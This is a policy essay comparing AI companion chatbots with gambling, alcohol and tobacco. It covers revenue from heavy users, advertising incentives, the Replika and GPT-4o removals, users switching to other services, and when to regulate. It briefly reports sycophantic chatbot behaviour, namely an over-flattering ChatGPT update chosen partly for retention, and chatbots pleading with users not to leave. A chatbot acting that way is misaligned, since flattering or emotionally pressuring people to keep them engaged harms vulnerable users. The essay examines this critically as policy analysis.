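All these surveys depend on people's memory of what they spent, and that memory is poor. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a test in which only 4.1% of an Australian betting site's customers could state their result for the past 30 days to within 10%. Forrest and McHale instead used the records of 139,152 British online accounts. The 1% of customers who staked the most provided 37.4% of the companies' revenue, the top 5% provided 66.9%, and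 the bottom half provided about 0.5%.

Account records don't show who has a disorder, and some big spenders can afford their losses. *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a study in which only 29% of the highest spenders were problem gamblers. A researcher on an American study of online gambling told Clark, of UC San Diego, that the people with the worst problems are likely to be lower-income gamblers who spend less. A company could therefore protect its biggest spenders and still miss many of the people it harms.

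Alcohol companies also depend on heavy users. *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (2018) estimates that people who drank more than the official guidelines provided 68% of sales revenue, and that the heaviest-drinking 4% of the population provided 23%. Many of these people don't have an alcohol disorder, so neither figure measures the industry's income from addiction. If everyone had kept to the guidelines, sales revenue could have fallen by 38%, or £13 billion.

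No outsider has published a similar figure for chatbots, but a rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT's subscriptions depend much less on troubled users. About 5% of users paid, according to press reports in 2025. Even if every user whom OpenAI counted as unusually attached to ChatGPT (0.15% of the total) had a standard subscription, they would have made up only 3% of subscribers (0.15 ÷ 5). OpenAI's definition of attachment may be narrow, and the calculation leaves out advertising. A regulator could require each company to report how much of its revenue comes from its heaviest users.

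### When heavy use is profitable

Each answer a chatbot gives costs the company money. Suppose that cost is one cent, and compare a light user with a heavy one under three ways of charging. The prices are invented.

| Monthly profit from one user | 300 messages | 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | $17 | −$10 |
| Advertising worth 2 cents a message | $3 | $30 |
| Paid messages at 5 cents each | $12 | $120 |

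A company that charges a flat fee profits most from subscribers who rarely use the product. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it so much. With advertising or paid messages, heavy users become the most valuable customers.

A flat fee still gives a company some reason to encourage attachment, because people who are fond of a chatbot are less likely to cancel. Investors also value user growth, even when those users lose the company money. Brookings makes the stronger claim that companion companies "need to keep users on for as long as possible", but gives no financial data to support it. The claim is probably true of apps that sell gifts and paid messages, but not of every chatbot.

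The public evidence about OpenAI's incentives is mixed. The company said in August 2025 that it didn't judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks. But in November 2025, The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. It also reported that OpenAI had chosen the over-flattering update of April 2025 partly because people in tests were more likely to come back each day. A target for daily users rewards the company for getting people to use ChatGPT habitually, though not for keeping them in long conversations.

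ChatGPT now carries advertisements, so each extra conversation with a user who sees them can bring in money. This gives OpenAI less financial reason to want that user to stop. In the table's example, a tax would have to take more than half of the advertising revenue to make heavy use unprofitable. Maryland's tax on digital advertising, the first in the United States, has a top rate of 10%.

### What people lose when a chatbot changes

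Smokers lose little of lasting value when they quit. In a four-country survey published by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues in 2004, about 90% of smokers said they would not start smoking if they could live their lives again. But a chatbot may be the only thing a person can talk to at 3 a.m., and in some trials chatbots brought users at least brief comfort. Two abrupt changes to chatbots show how much some users can miss them.

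In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from its companion app, Replika. That month Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Users said that companions they had talked to for years had become cold overnight. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide helplines. In March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users' posts expressed more negative emotion and mentioned mental health problems more often after the change than before it.

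OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, the model that many users found warmest. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and it restored the model for subscribers within days. Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some people missed GPT-4o as a tool for their work and others as a companion.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Many families blamed GPT-4o in lawsuits over suicides and delusions, so OpenAI also had a safety reason not to keep it for the users who loved it.

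This evidence comes mostly from people upset enough to post, and it doesn't show how they felt six months later. Their grief may mean that the chatbot was helping them or that they had become dependent on it. People who quit smoking feel dreadful for weeks, so distress at losing something isn't evidence that it was beneficial.

How people feel after the distress has passed matters most. Gemma Taylor and colleagues pooled 26 studies in 2014 and found that people who stopped smoking became less anxious and depressed than those who kept smoking. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and the users ended up slightly happier. A similar trial could pay heavy users of AI companions to stop for a month, with support available, and follow them for a year. If they ended up better off, restrictions would be much easier to justify.

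Until then, regulators should avoid forcing sudden changes unless a chatbot is putting people in immediate danger. A company could give three months' notice, phase in the new version and let users keep a copy of their conversations. These steps would cost little and would ease the change, as nicotine patches have long done for people quitting cigarettes.

### Where users go instead

A restriction can also push people towards something worse. Australia's high cigarette taxes have created a large illegal market, and revenue from the tax fell from A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 to about A$7.4 billion in 2024–25, though this was partly because people smoked less. Taxes can also lose influence over smokers who have switched to illegal cigarettes. *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption* (Divino, Ehrl and colleagues, 2023) found that Brazilians who smoked illegal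 brands were less sensitive to price than other smokers, whatever their age or income.

In gambling, the customers most likely to leave licensed operators are the ones the rules are meant to protect. A monthly loss limit doesn't affect someone who bets £5 on a Saturday, but it gives a heavy gambler a reason to look for an offshore site. Forrest and McHale warn that checks and limits could drive high spenders to unlicensed operators. If just the top 1% of spenders left, British companies would lose over a third of their online revenue, and the regulator could no longer require anyone to watch over those customers.

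People can switch chatbots even more easily. A user who finds ChatGPT too cold can install another app in a minute or, with more effort, run a free model on a laptop. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

A model running on someone's own computer has no crisis protocol, and nobody can correct it if it starts to encourage a delusion. But it sends no notifications, and no company profits when the user stays up talking to it. A small commercial app based abroad may be worse, because it can have weak safeguards and an owner with a strong reason to prolong conversations.

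A rule can do good even if some users leave for the alternatives, as long as not too many do. Suppose a rule lowers the risk of serious harm by 30% for people who stay, while the alternatives are three times as risky as the original product was. If a share *s* of users leaves, the average risk changes from 1 to 0.7(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, so the rule lowers average risk only if fewer than about 13% of users leave. The limit would be lower if the people who left were already at higher risk, which seems likely.

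Australia's blocking of offshore betting sites is easy to get round, yet Room judges that it has substantially limited offshore gambling. App stores and payment companies could similarly make unregulated AI companions harder to find and pay for. Most people won't set up a model themselves if a mainstream chatbot is good enough. Regulators can therefore be strict about behaviour that few users would miss, such as pleading with someone not to leave. They should be more careful about removing warmth altogether, because many users would go elsewhere to find it.

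### Acting early or waiting

Bernstein, a law professor, argues in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that governments can easily change a new technology for only a short time. She points out that academics called for years for social media companies to build in privacy. By the time the public and politicians listened, the companies had built their businesses on holding people's attention, and children had grown used to the result. AI companion companies are still working out how to make money, and fewer teenagers depend on their products than on social media.

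Gambling supports her argument, because people outside an industry can also come to depend on its profits. British betting companies pay about a tenth of what they make from British horse racing back to the sport, mainly for prize money. Forrest and McHale estimate that the top 1% of racing bettors, about 60,000 people, provide more than half of the companies' racing revenue. A limit that protected those bettors would also take money from jockeys, trainers and racecourses, which gives them a reason to oppose it. Advertisers and app stores could come to depend on heavy chatbot use in the same way.

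The argument for waiting to regulate is that nobody yet knows which harm matters most. A law written in early 2023 might have focused on Replika's erotic role play. Two years later, the most serious complaints were about flattery and delusions on a general-purpose assistant. Many state laws require reminders that a chatbot is an AI, which adults already know, so these rules may be aimed at the wrong problem.

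Tobacco regulation shows that an official test can measure the wrong thing. In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began testing cigarettes on smoking machines so that smokers could compare brands. The test made "light" cigarettes look safer, and the Commission didn't withdraw its support for it until 2008. A rule that judged chatbots by minutes of use, or by how often they displayed a helpline number, could go wrong in the same way.

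In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the problem as a dilemma. Early on, a government can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become difficult and expensive. Bernstein accepts that acting early may restrict benefits that nobody can foresee, but argues that societies usually act too late and that an age limit could be temporary.

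Her argument is strongest for the way companies make money, which is hard to change once staff, investors and advertisers rely on it. A ban on selling paid messages to minors, for example, would cost companies little now and far more in ten years. It would still make sense if the main harm turned out not to be dependence. Detailed rules about what a chatbot may say are more likely to become outdated, so legislatures should give them an expiry date and require new evidence before renewing them.
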